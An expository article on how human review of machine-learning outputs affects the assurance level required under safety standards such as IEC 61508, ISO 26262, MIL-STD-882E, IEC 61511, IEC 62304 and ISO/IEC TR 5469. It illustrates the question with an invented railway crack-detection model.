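# Human review of machine-learning decisions and the assurance level a system needs

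## The three configurations and what an assurance level measures

In human review of machine-learning decisions, a person checks a machine-learning model's output or uses it to make their own decision. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from examples in its training data rather than from instructions somebody wrote. Carmakers, railways, aircraft manufacturers and hospitals use such models or want to, including for tasks in which a mistake can kill. Safety standards in these industries assign components an assurance level, which sets how rigorous their development must be and how much evidence the developer must produce. High levels are expensive to meet, and it is often unclear how to meet them at all with machine learning, so developers have good reason to ask whether a human reviewer allows a lower one.

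Machine-learning models make some errors even when their developers do everything properly. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, contrast this with conventional software, where failures come from mistakes in the specification or the code and disciplined development can reduce them to an acceptable level. A trained model behaves statistically, so they would count its error rate toward the rate of dangerous failures that a standard allows the system. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) similarly concludes that image-recognition models "will never be perfect" and that the surrounding system must be designed to allow for their errors. Adding a human reviewer is one way to do this.

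### One section of track, three configurations

In an invented example, a railway's inspection train photographs the rails, and a model examines the images for cracks. If a section of line has a crack that could break the rail under a train, the section must close until a crew repairs it. Otherwise it stays open.

In the final-decision configuration, the model's output takes effect without a person reviewing it first. The model classifies the images of a section as sound or cracked, and the signalling system keeps the section open or closes it. An inspector may read the log the next morning. If the model misses a crack, trains keep running over it until the next inspection run or until a driver reports a jolt. A false alarm closes the line, and passengers wait while someone inspects a sound rail.

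In the verified-proposal configuration, the model proposes "keep open" or "close", and the inspector, who sees the images together with the proposal, must check and confirm it before it takes effect. If the model misses a crack, the line stays open only if the inspector accepts the wrong "keep open". The inspector can also reject false alarms, but may reject a correct "close" and so allow an accident that the model alone would have prevented.

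In the information-only configuration, the model supplies information without recommending a decision, and a person decides. For example, the model might outline dark lines on the rail surface and print each line's length beside it. The inspector looks at the images, judges whether a line is a crack or a smear of grease, and decides whether to order the closure. If the model fails to outline a crack, the inspector can still find it in the photograph, but only by searching the whole picture and not just the outlined areas.

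The first of these would be a large step on a real railway. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railway SNCF and other companies, divides safety-critical railway work into tasks that machines perform, such as signalling and speed control, and tasks that people perform, such as driving and visual checks. The authorities have certified the machines, which behave deterministically and contain no machine learning. Detailed regulations and a three-year safety cycle for staff cover the human tasks. Giving the track images to a model moves a visual check from the human group to the machine group, with the certification duties that go with it. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at the train manufacturer Alstom, reports that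 railways still apply AI only where safety does not depend on it.

### Hazard, severity and the levels

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, here a cracked rail on an open line. Severity is how bad the worst credible outcome would be, here a derailment with deaths. Risk combines severity with how often the outcome occurs. In an overview of its basic safety standard, IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) describes how engineers use risk to set a requirement. They first ask what risk society accepts in the context. They then define a safety function, an action that prevents the hazardous event or reduces its consequences, and decide how reliably it must work. One of IEC's examples is a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, and must reduce the risk by a factor of 150. On the invented railway, the safety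 function is to close any section whose rail has a dangerous crack.

Suppose that without any safety function an accident kills one person about every ten years. IEC calculates that a function with a risk reduction of 80 lengthens that interval to about 800 years. The accident is just as deadly when it happens. Likewise, an inspector who confirms closures does not make a derailment less severe if one still happens after the review.

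Three families of assurance level recur in what follows:

- The safety integrity level (SIL) of IEC 61508 and the railway standards grades a safety function from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding.
- The automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) is the corresponding grade for road vehicles in the standard ISO 26262.
- The development assurance level (DAL) of civil aviation runs from E up to A, and engineers assign it from the severity of losing a function, taking the system's architecture into account.

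SILs have numerical bands. The first two columns of figures below come from IEC and from Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*, and the last comes from Lefebvre Renard and colleagues.

| Level | Risk reduction factor | Probability of failure when needed | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour (railways) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
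| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The probability applies to functions that act only when needed, and the hourly rate to functions that run all the time. On both measures, adjacent levels differ by a factor of ten. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that on the Copenhagen metro, the interlocking that keeps trains off conflicting routes is SIL 4 and the control of the vehicle doors is SIL 3. A SIL 4 function that runs continuously may fail dangerously once in roughly 11,000 to 114,000 years. For human review to justify moving the track model down one level, the inspector has to make up the factor of ten by stopping about nine in ten of the model's dangerous errors.

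A level also sets rules for how people must work, and for software these rules are most of what a level requires. IEC separates random hardware failures, which come from wear, from systematic failures, such as a wrong specification or a programming error, and gives systematic failures as the reason for introducing SILs. It cites a study of 34 control-system incidents, 44 per cent of which had their primary cause in the specification. More than 60 per cent of the failures were in the system before it entered service. Experience in use can substitute for disciplined development, but it takes a long time to accumulate. Braband and Schäbe put the requirement at 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, which would take a single installation some 34,000 years.

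This makes it hard to say what level a model with a given accuracy has reached. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues observe that models typically aim for 80 to 99 per cent accuracy and that this falls short of the SIL rates. They are very likely right, but accuracy is measured per image and a SIL per hour. Delseny and colleagues show the conversion for a car that must recognise obstacles. A model that makes one error in a thousand fails 0.06 times an hour in a city, where it meets an obstacle every minute, and 0.001 times an hour in the countryside, where it meets one every hour. On the invented railway, if the model misses one dangerous crack in a thousand and such a crack turns up once in a hundred hours of inspection, it misses one per 100,000 hours, which is just outside the SIL 1 band. On a better-kept line with a tenth as many cracks, the same model would meet the numerical requirement for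 SIL 1.

### System risk, the model's level and the degree of automation

People often conflate three quantities when they speak of "the safety level of the AI". The risk of the whole system is how often trains derail on this line, from any cause, and with what consequences. The level assigned to the model determines what work its developers must do and what evidence they must provide. The degree of automation is how much of the job machines do. A change in one of these need not bring a matching change in the others.

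The model's assurance level depends on both the system's risk and its architecture. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) begins with the system's safety requirements and allocates a share of them to the machine-learning component, taking account of the architecture and the operating environment. At that stage, the share does not depend on the learning technique or on any accuracy metric. Suppose the invented railway adds an ultrasonic probe that finds cracks by itself and can close the line. The image model is then responsible for less of the system's safety and may need a lower level, even though the process is more automated and the railway has added no human reviewer. Conversely, a railway where people do nearly everything by hand can still depend on one measurement from one model, and that model then needs strong evidence.

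Delseny and colleagues compare the model's own uncertainty with the risk that the system can accept, and distinguish three situations:

- The uncertainty is far below the acceptable risk. Ordinary engineering faults then dominate, and existing standards suffice.
- The two are of the same order. The model may then stand directly in line with the feared event, provided that its engineering follows the standards and the combined errors stay within the limit.
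- The uncertainty is well above the acceptable risk. Stricter development rules are then beside the point, because perfect engineering would leave the statistical errors where they are. The system needs something independent of the model that filters its errors out.

A human reviewer could be that filter, but this does not remove the risk. The railway must now demand of the inspector much of what it no longer demands of the model, and it needs evidence that the inspector meets those demands.

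The usual reference for the degree of automation is *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It splits a task into four functions that a designer can automate separately and to different extents: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has since graded AI applications on a comparable scale. The three configurations differ mainly in the deciding function.

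| Function | Final-decision | Verified-proposal | Information-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Cameras | Cameras | Cameras |
| Analysing it | Model | Model, then inspector | Model in part, then inspector |
| Deciding | Model | Model proposes, inspector confirms or rejects | Inspector |
| Acting | Signalling system | Signalling system, after confirmation | Signalling system, on the inspector's order |

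A machine can carry out the action in any of the three configurations without changing which configuration it is. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. Railway inspectors who confirm a model's proposals are doing different work from when they searched every image unaided, so their earlier performance is weak evidence of how well they will check the model.

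### The simple thesis and the cases on its border

On a simple reading of the table, the more human review a model gets, the lower the assurance level it needs. The track model would need the highest level when it decides alone, a lower one when an inspector confirms its proposals, and the lowest, or none, when it only supplies information. The reduction at each step is the credit for human review. Its size should depend on the catch rate, which is the share of the model's dangerous errors that the person detects and corrects.

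Braband and Schäbe come close to the thesis in a list of typical applications, where they write that assistance systems need "normally no SIL if a human can always override the system". They reason that the level depends on the consequence of a failure and on whether other measures can reduce the risk. They ask for a hazard and risk analysis in every case, even if it finds that no SIL is necessary. The override condition is also strict, because the inspector can always override the track model only if the images arrive before the next train, the crack is visible in them, and the railway lets an inspector stop traffic on suspicion.

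Other engineers are more wary. IEC lists "information-based decision support tools where erroneous results affect safety" among typical safety-related systems, so a model that recommends nothing can still fall within the standard's scope. Similarly, Delseny and colleagues note that missed and false detections are already a strong concern for makers of driver-assistance systems, even though the driver remains fully responsible.

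The thesis also depends on being able to tell which configuration a product belongs to. The product's label is unreliable, so it is safer to trace one missed crack through the process and check whether anybody had to look at the evidence before the next train passed. Even systems under human supervision differ on this. Delseny and colleagues put a driver who keeps their hands on the wheel of a self-steering car in the same class as a doctor who reviews a computer's diagnosis. But the steering takes effect before the driver can object, which makes it a final decision with a chance to intervene, whereas the diagnosis takes effect only after the doctor reviews it.

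Many products mix the configurations. *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (Andersen and Maalej, 2023) describes active moderation, in which the model handles the cases it is confident about and passes the uncertain ones to a person. This saves labour but, as the paper acknowledges, cannot catch every error. A crack that the model confidently classifies as a shadow never reaches the inspector, so the model makes the final decision on it. The same happens if the inspector reviews only the proposals to close because closures are costly. That review removes false alarms but cannot catch missed cracks.

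A ranked list is harder to classify. Suppose the model sorts ten thousand images by how suspicious they look and recommends nothing, and the inspector has time for only the first two hundred. If the dangerous crack is in the image ranked 4,000th, nobody looks at it and the section stays open, much as if the model had ordered that it stay open. The list would be information-only if the inspector worked through all of it, which depends more on staffing than on software. Andersen and Maalej write that a system in which a person makes every decision scales badly with the workload and risks that person blindly trusting false evidence.

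In the last case, the inspector confirms proposals without looking at them. The procedure requires the inspector to check each proposal before pressing "confirm", but after some hundreds of correct proposals the inspector presses it as fast as the images load. Psychologists call this tendency to follow a machine's output against other evidence automation bias, and it can occur in people who are not lazy. On paper, the railway uses the verified-proposal configuration, with a person's name recorded against every open section. In practice, when the model misses a crack, its decision is final, even though it was developed to a lower level because the inspector was supposed to check its proposals.

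## Safety standards that set the level by how much control people keep

Safety engineers had to decide how far to rely on human intervention long before machine learning. Several general standards contain rules for when a person's ability to step in may lower the requirements on a component. Four of them work in different ways:

- MIL-STD-882E, for US military equipment, grades how much control the software has and combines that grade with severity.
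- ISO 26262, for road vehicles, grades how many drivers could avoid harm after a failure.
- IEC 61511, for refineries, chemical plants and other process industries, limits the risk reduction that a company may claim for an operator's response to an alarm.
- IEC 62304, for medical software, lets a control outside the software, such as a clinical procedure, lower the software's class.

### Software control categories in US military systems

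The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, explains how military programs should find and reduce hazards in the equipment they buy. Engineers rate most hazards by severity and probability. For software, they replace probability with five categories of how much control the software has over the hardware, because the failure rate of a single software function is very hard to determine and cannot be found from past data.

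| Category | What the software does | What else can prevent the accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware | Nothing that can detect the failure and intervene safely |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | For control: independent safety mechanisms that have time to intervene. For displays: a fault or delay lets the accident happen |
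| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or generates safety-critical information for critical decisions | Redundant, independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition |
| 4. Influential | Generates safety-related information that an operator uses in decisions | Avoiding the accident takes no operator action |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control and provides no safety-significant information | Not applicable |

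Engineers then combine the category with the severity of the possible accident to get a software criticality index, where 1 is the most demanding. A catastrophic accident could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one causes the loss of at least a day's work, and a negligible one does less harm than that.

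| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the minimum work. At index 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they may omit the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing. If developers skip required work, the program must record the software's contribution to risk as high at index 1, serious at index 2, medium at index 3 or low at index 4. The program manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

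More human control does not always reduce the assurance work required. If someone could die, the index is 1 in both category 1 and category 2, so a safeguard that moves the software from category 1 to category 2 saves no work. Human control makes more difference when the worst outcome is a critical injury, because each step from category 1 to category 4 then lowers the required rigor by one level.

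### The three configurations in the military matrix

A final-decision model is in category 1 or 2. The invented railway's track model is in category 1 if nothing can detect a missed crack before the next train arrives. It moves to category 2 if an independent ultrasonic probe has time to find the crack and close the line. A self-steering car with a supervising driver would also be in category 2 if the driver has time to take over. A derailment or a car crash can kill, so the index is 1 in each case.

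The verified-proposal configuration looks like category 3, where a person completes the software's command. Tran, Tran and Tran (2022), in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, describe this arrangement as software that cannot start an action until an independent party agrees. It suits a weapon because a launcher does no harm while it waits for an officer's agreement. On the railway, the dangerous failure is failing to act on a crack. If sections stay open while proposals wait for the inspector, trains can run over the crack before anyone has looked at it. To fit the category, the railway would have to keep each section closed until both the model and the inspector had cleared it.

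Category 3 also requires independence, which Tran and colleagues break down into six conditions. Independent controllers:

- receive data from different sources
- make independent decisions
- take independent actions
- come from independent development
- operate independently
- fail independently

The inspector fails the test on data because they examine the same photographs as the model, so dirt on the lens could hide a crack from both. An inspector who sees the model's proposal before looking at the images probably fails the test on decisions too. On this reading, the inspector's check would not bring the track model into category 3, and its index would stay at 1. The case for category 3 would be much stronger if a second inspector used an ultrasonic probe without seeing the proposal. Even then, the index would only move to 2, and the developer could skip the code analysis. That is a modest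 reduction in work for a machine-learning model, whose behaviour comes mostly from its training data.

Software that only displays information can have the same index as software that acts alone. It falls into category 2 if it shows safety-significant information "requiring immediate operator entity to execute a predetermined action". For example, the track model might outline a crack on the screen of a dispatcher whose instructions are to stop the approaching train. If the outline fails to appear, nobody stops the train. The model's index is therefore 1, although it neither recommends an action nor controls the train.

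Category 4 is for information that an operator uses but that "does not require operator action to avoid a mishap". A monthly chart of rail wear, which planners use to schedule grinding, would qualify if separate inspections find the dangerous cracks. Its index would be 3, even on a line where a derailment could kill people. Category 3 covers software that supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions when several redundant, independent mechanisms also detect and display each hazard. The information-only configuration can therefore fall into category 2, 3 or 4, so it does not always need the lowest level.

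In a note on category 2 displays, the drafters assume that "the time available does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response. Read literally, this means the operator has no time to spare and may have too little, so the drafters may have reversed the two times. Tran and colleagues read the category as covering information that arrives early enough for someone to control the hazard, which makes more sense. Either way, a railway that relies on its dispatcher would need to know how long the dispatcher takes to react and how far away the train is.

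Tran and colleagues found little published guidance on how to assign the categories. In the method they propose, engineers start every safety-significant function in category 1 and move it to a less demanding category only when its structure matches that category's description. If several functions share a piece of software, the software takes the most demanding of their categories. The developer thus has to justify any credit for a human reviewer, which seems the right approach.

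Smith (2018), in *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, tried to quantify the categories. A fault tree combines the probabilities of individual failures into the probability of an accident. Smith assumed that the software always fails, that an operator errs once in 1,000 times, and that a piece of hardware fails once in 10,000. If an operator is the only safeguard behind a display, the probability of an accident is then 1 in 1,000, which Smith places in category 2. With two independent hardware safeguards, the probability is 1 in 100 million, where Smith's range for category 3 begins, and a single reviewer with the assumed error rate cannot reach that level.

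Smith recommends operator verification as one way to reach a less demanding category and reduce work such as code analysis. But the result depends entirely on the operator's error rate, which is an assumption. If the operator misses one failure in ten, the probability of an accident rises to 1 in 10. Under Smith's rule of thumb, the software could then be in either category 2 or category 1.

The Department of Defense is wary of relying on people to reduce risk. It ranks measures by effectiveness, from designs that remove the hazard down to signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Programs should avoid relying only on this last group to control a catastrophic or critical hazard. They must also validate the effectiveness of every measure they select by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection, so a written rule that an inspector must confirm each proposal would not be enough.

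The Department of Defense has amended the 2012 text once, in *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), known as Change 1. It came out on 27 September 2023, and no later edition had followed by September 2026. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, explains that Change 1 was meant to add the protection of civilians, and lists no edits to the software tables. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a technical group had identified 62 gaps in the standard, but that the Air Force would prepare a version F only if the department's standardization council approved a revision.

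### Controllability in road vehicles

Carmakers count the driver's ability to prevent harm more directly. Under ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the part of ISO 26262 that covers hazard analysis, engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how likely the driver or other people at risk are to gain enough control to avoid the harm, with C3 being the least likely.

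A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an ASIL. If none of the ratings is zero, adding up their digits gives the same result. A total of 7 is ASIL A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D, the most demanding level. At 6 or below, ordinary quality management is enough.

In *Agonising Over ASILs*, Ellims and Monkhouse (2018) describe a hazard from their work on electric motors that fit inside a car's wheels. If one motor delivers the wrong torque, the car starts to turn to one side. If this happens at speed on a motorway, exposure is E4 because drivers are often on motorways, and severity is S3 because someone could die. The ASIL then depends on how many drivers can correct the turn.

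| Controllability | Drivers able to avoid harm | Total | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | Fewer than 90% | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | D |
| C2 | At least 90% | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | C |
| C1 | At least 99% | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | B |

The steps resemble the factor of ten between adjacent SILs. At 90 per cent, up to one driver in ten comes to harm, and at 99 per cent, up to one in a hundred. Below 90 per cent, drivers' ability to handle a fault does not lower its rating, so a fault that 80 per cent of drivers could handle gets the same rating as one that nobody could.

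The comparison with SILs has limits. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* points out that this way of setting levels differs considerably from the strict dependability targets of IEC 61508. The percentages also come from an annex that ISO labels informative, so they are guidance, not requirements. They are percentages of drivers rather than of errors, so they are not equivalent to a catch rate. For example, nine drivers in ten might correct every fault of this kind while the tenth corrects none.

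Ellims and Monkhouse call controllability the main way to change the risk of a device failure. The speed and geometry of a collision largely determine its severity, and exposure depends on where people drive. Still, engineers have some freedom in both ratings. S3 is the natural severity rating for the worst case, but fewer than 10 per cent of accidents cause injuries in the top two grades of the usual injury scale, which could justify a lower severity rating. With S2, the three rows of the table would read C, B and A, so a choice about how to read accident statistics would change the ASIL as much as a tenfold improvement in drivers.

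Showing which controllability class a fault belongs in is hard. Engineers must give a rationale, but Ellims and Monkhouse found little guidance in the standard on how to build the evidence. Testing takes many drivers, even if all of them succeed. A random sample of 29 is needed to show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent of all drivers would succeed, and 299 to show the same for 99 per cent.

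The driver's task matters as much as the number of drivers who take part. Ellims and Monkhouse cite research in which drivers' braking reactions ranged from 0.32 seconds to more than four seconds. In another study they cite, on disasters, only 10 to 20 per cent of people stay calm, and about 75 per cent are stunned and bewildered. But drivers do well when the situation triggers a learned response. They correct for a gust of wind within about 0.2 seconds, before conscious thought begins. When Ellims and Monkhouse injected torque faults into a test car, the driver's reactions over 89 runs were similarly quick. In one run the driver began to correct after about 0.2 seconds and finished after about half a second.

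The vehicle's design also affects controllability. In the same tests, a torque error of 600 newton-metres turned the car at about the highest rate drivers could tolerate in earlier studies. An engineer can therefore limit the torque to get a better rating, without requiring more of the driver.

Few machine-learning errors are as easy to notice as a wrong torque, which pushes the driver sideways and pulls at the steering wheel. When a camera model fails to detect a pedestrian, the driver feels nothing and has to notice the pedestrian without help, then realise that the car is not going to brake. Ellims and Monkhouse write that nobody can be sure what a driver will do after the first half second. Boeing made assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond before the two 737 MAX crashes. Evidence that a high share of drivers can correct a sudden turn is therefore poor evidence that they can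 correct a perception error.

Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, studied systems that steer continuously to keep a car in its lane. They found that some hazards can have different ASILs depending on the malfunction and the level of automation. They treat driver inattention as a foreseeable misuse, particularly in cars that steer and control speed but still need supervision. If engineers rated a power-steering system on the assumption that someone is holding the wheel, they may need to revise that analysis when an automated driving system uses it to steer.

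The ASIL covers only malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, because ISO excludes their nominal performance from the standard. A camera model can run exactly as its developers built it and still miss a pedestrian in low sun. The ASIL does not limit how often that may happen, however well drivers can control the car.

Ellims and Monkhouse object more broadly to how much attention engineers give to ASILs. A demanding development process helps people find errors, but only if they know what an error looks like. They argue that if the safety goals are wrong, it makes no difference whether the ASIL is right. A company whose model is reviewed by people should therefore define which wrong outputs are dangerous before it argues about how many the reviewer will catch.

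### The limit on credit for alarm response

Process plants use SILs, and IEC 61511 adapts the general rules of IEC 61508 to these plants. Engineers divide a plant's protection into layers, such as an alarm with an operator's response, an automatic shutdown and a relief valve. Each layer stops some of the dangerous sequences that get past the others. The control system that runs the plant from day to day can count as a layer, but the company may claim a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for it. Most alarms reach the operator through this control system, so the same limit normally applies to the operator's response.

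For example, suppose that without protection a storage tank would overflow about once in 10 years, and that the company can tolerate one overflow in 5,000 years. The company needs a risk reduction factor of 500. An automatic shutdown that provides all of this must meet SIL 2. If an operator also responds to a high-level alarm and the company claims the full factor of 10, the shutdown only has to provide a factor of 50, so SIL 1 is enough.

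The factor of 10 is a ceiling, and engineers have to justify each claim. The standard's requirements for protection layers and common practice in the industry lead to these conditions:

- The alarm must not depend on the fault that caused the trouble. If the tank overflows because its level gauge has stuck, an alarm connected to that gauge stays silent.
- Someone must always be there to receive the alarm, and must be able to recognise it among the others.
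- The operator needs enough time to work out what is wrong and act, and the plant needs time to respond. Companies often require at least 10 to 30 minutes in total.
- The response must be written down and practised, and must be able to stop the overflow.

An illustrative table in the third part of IEC 61511 gives a failure probability of 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm, which matches the limit of 10 on the risk reduction factor a company can claim for that response. For a person under stress, the table gives 0.5 to 1. The limit applies however skilled the operator is. To claim a factor of more than 10, a company must develop the alarm equipment under IEC 61511 as a safety function in its own right and also show that the operator is reliable enough.

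The credit covers the whole chain from the sensor through the alarm and the operator to the valve. If a machine-learning model raises the alarm, it is part of that chain, and the operator cannot make up for an alarm that never sounds. The company may use the credit to lower the SIL of the separate shutdown system, but not to justify using a poor model. The same reasoning would apply to a railway dispatcher who stops trains only when the track model outlines a crack, but not to an inspector who examines every image.

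### Clinical procedures and the class of medical software

IEC 62304 sets out how manufacturers must develop and maintain medical software. Manufacturers first assume that the software will fail, with a probability of 1, and then consider what could happen to the patient. Smith's fault trees follow a similar convention from a US military handbook, which sets the probability of software errors to 1 unless analysis or other assurance supports a lower figure.

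Since an amendment in 2015, the standard has defined its three classes as follows:

- Class A: the software cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or the risk is acceptable after the manufacturer takes account of controls outside the software.
- Class B: the risk is still unacceptable with those controls, but the possible harm is a non-serious injury.
- Class C: the risk is still unacceptable with those controls, and the possible harm is death or serious injury.

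The outside controls may be hardware, an independent software system or healthcare procedures. The 2006 edition allowed a reduction only for hardware controls, and only by one class, so a clinician's check could not lower the class before the amendment. Class C still applies to any software the manufacturer has not yet classified.

A hypothetical program that calculates doses of a chemotherapy drug would be in class C without outside controls, because an overdose could kill. Suppose a pharmacist also calculates each dose from the patient's chart without seeing the program's answer, and the pump has a separate limit on the dose it can deliver. If these controls make the risk acceptable, the program drops directly to class A. If the pharmacist only reads the program's answer and signs it, the manufacturer's file may still list a "pharmacist check", but the case for lowering the class is much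 weaker.

In class C, the manufacturer must document the detailed design of each software unit. Class B does not require this, but it does require an architecture, checks on the units and integration testing. Class A requires none of these, though the manufacturer must still specify and test the software as a whole. Moving from class C to class A is a large reduction to base on a pharmacist's second calculation, because the manufacturer does not run that procedure. A hospital short of pharmacists may drop the calculation, and the software will still have been developed only to class A requirements.

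IEC 62304 does not specify how often the pharmacist must catch wrong doses. The manufacturer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using criteria it set itself under ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices. It may use data on how often pharmacists catch wrong doses, but no catch rate automatically moves the software into a lower safety class.

### What the standards require of the person

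All four standards give credit for what a person can do before harm occurs, but they spell out the conditions in very different detail.

| | MIL-STD-882E | ISO 26262 | IEC 61511 | IEC 62304 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to detect the failure and intervene | Enough to regain control, as part of the controllability rating | Enough for the operator to act and the plant to respond | Part of the risk assessment |
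| Detectability | Fault detection and a warning to whoever must act | Part of the controllability rating | A clear alarm that reaches someone | Part of the risk assessment |
| Independence | Independent mechanisms, with redundancy in category 3 | Not a separate condition for the driver | Alarm independent of the initial fault and of the other layers | Control must be outside the software |
| Prepared action | Predetermined action for urgent displays | Expected reactions such as braking or steering | Written and practised response | Healthcare procedure, with no set form |
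| Figure for the person | None | 90% and 99% of drivers | Risk reduction of at most 10 | None |

IEC 61511 is the most explicit about the person and has the firmest limit. MIL-STD-882E is strict about independence but leaves engineers to judge whether they have achieved it. IEC 62304 leaves the most to judgement. ISO 26262 uses percentages to define its classes, but engineers often have to estimate a fault's class without testing enough drivers to know.

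The standards give different credit to a reviewer who stops nine in ten of a component's dangerous failures, any of which could kill. If that means nine in ten drivers can avoid harm, a car component at ASIL D falls to ASIL C. In a process plant, the tenfold risk reduction lowers the SIL of the remaining safeguard by one level if the alarm meets the conditions. In the US military matrix, the index stays at 1 unless there are also redundant, independent safeguards. Medical software would probably stay in class C, because the standard assumes it will fail and one failure in ten would still reach a patient. It would drop to class A if the manufacturer judged that risk acceptable.

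These levels do not measure the same thing. LaRue and Ruiz (2025), in *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, find no direct alignment between the risk levels of the car standard and the military one, so a one-level drop in one is not equivalent to a one-level drop in the other. Estimates of how reliable people are also differ by a factor of 100. Smith's operator fails once in 1,000 times, while an operator who earns the full alarm credit in a process plant may fail once in 10. Neither figure comes from measuring a reviewer at work.

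## Standards written for machine learning in safety functions and aviation

The four standards above were not written for machine learning, so engineers have to work out for themselves where a trained model fits. Newer guidance deals with such models directly. ISO and IEC have published a technical report on AI in safety functions in any industry, and EASA has published guidance for aviation. AMLAS, from the University of York, shows developers how to argue that a model is safe enough for the system it is part of. These documents appear to disagree about whether human review can lower the requirements a model has to meet.

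### Usage levels and technology classes

The technical report is ISO/IEC TR 5469, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is an identical edition of it. The report describes methods and imposes no requirements. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. To help engineers judge whether they can use AI anyway, the report classifies AI in two ways.

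The usage level depends on where the AI is and whether it can make decisions.

| Usage level | Where the AI is | Automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system | Possible |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, for example to diagnose faults | Not possible |
| B1 | Only in tools used during development | Possible in the function that developers build with it |
| B2 | Only in tools used during development | Not possible |
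| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | Not a criterion |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it has no effect | Not a criterion |

An AI system at level C might, for instance, change how often a safety system has to act.

The technology class depends on whether engineers know how to make the AI safe. In class I, they can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. In class III, they cannot identify such methods. One product can contain components of different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be in class I, while the network itself is more likely to be in class II or III. A simple model can be in class I if engineers set its parameters by hand or can check them after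 training.

On the invented railway, the track model is a neural network that reads images, so it is probably class II at best. In the final-decision configuration, its usage level is A1. If an inspector must confirm every proposal, the model cannot make an automated decision, which suggests A2. A model that only outlines dark lines would also be at A2 if the railway relies on the outlines to find cracks. The scheme would therefore give the verified-proposal and information-only configurations the same usage level.

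The report does not specify lighter requirements for A2 either. For a class II model, the table has the same entry, an "appropriate set of requirements", at every usage level from A1 to C. According to a footnote, engineers establish the set for each level from existing risk-reduction concepts and the report's later chapters. The set for A2 might be lighter, but the report does not specify how much lighter it could be. According to the report, the evaluation of an A2 system can also change with its role, because a diagnostic function may be critical to safety or contribute only slightly to it. This is close to the US military approach, where software that only displays information can be as critical as software that acts alone.

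The technology class makes a larger difference. For class III, the drafters know of no methods that reduce the risk enough at any level from A1 to C. If the track model is in class III, having an inspector confirm its proposals moves it from A1 to A2, where the same problem remains. A simpler model that engineers can check could fall into class I, where existing standards apply.

### When a human supervisor adds risk

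Clause 8.2 of TR 5469, on automation and control, describes a supervisor that validates or approves a system's decisions. The supervisor can be a technical function, or a person who intervenes in critical situations or acknowledges decisions. TR 5469 suggests supporting the person with a simulation of each decision's consequences. But it warns that human oversight sometimes fails to reduce risk to a suitable level and "can introduce additional risks".

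Their example is a self-driving car on a road with black ice. The car slows down, but the driver has not noticed the ice and does not understand why. The driver takes control, which puts the car in more danger.

This is a wrong override, like an inspector's rejection of a correct "close" on the railway. Any credit for human review should be reduced to allow for such cases. The controllability ratings in ISO 26262 do not include this reduction, because they leave out drivers who would cause harm when the system is working.

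An explanation such as "ice suspected" might have helped the driver. But the drafters point out that too much information can confuse people, and that a clear, coherent explanation can be inaccurate. A persuasive reason for a wrong "keep open" could make the inspector less likely to reject it.

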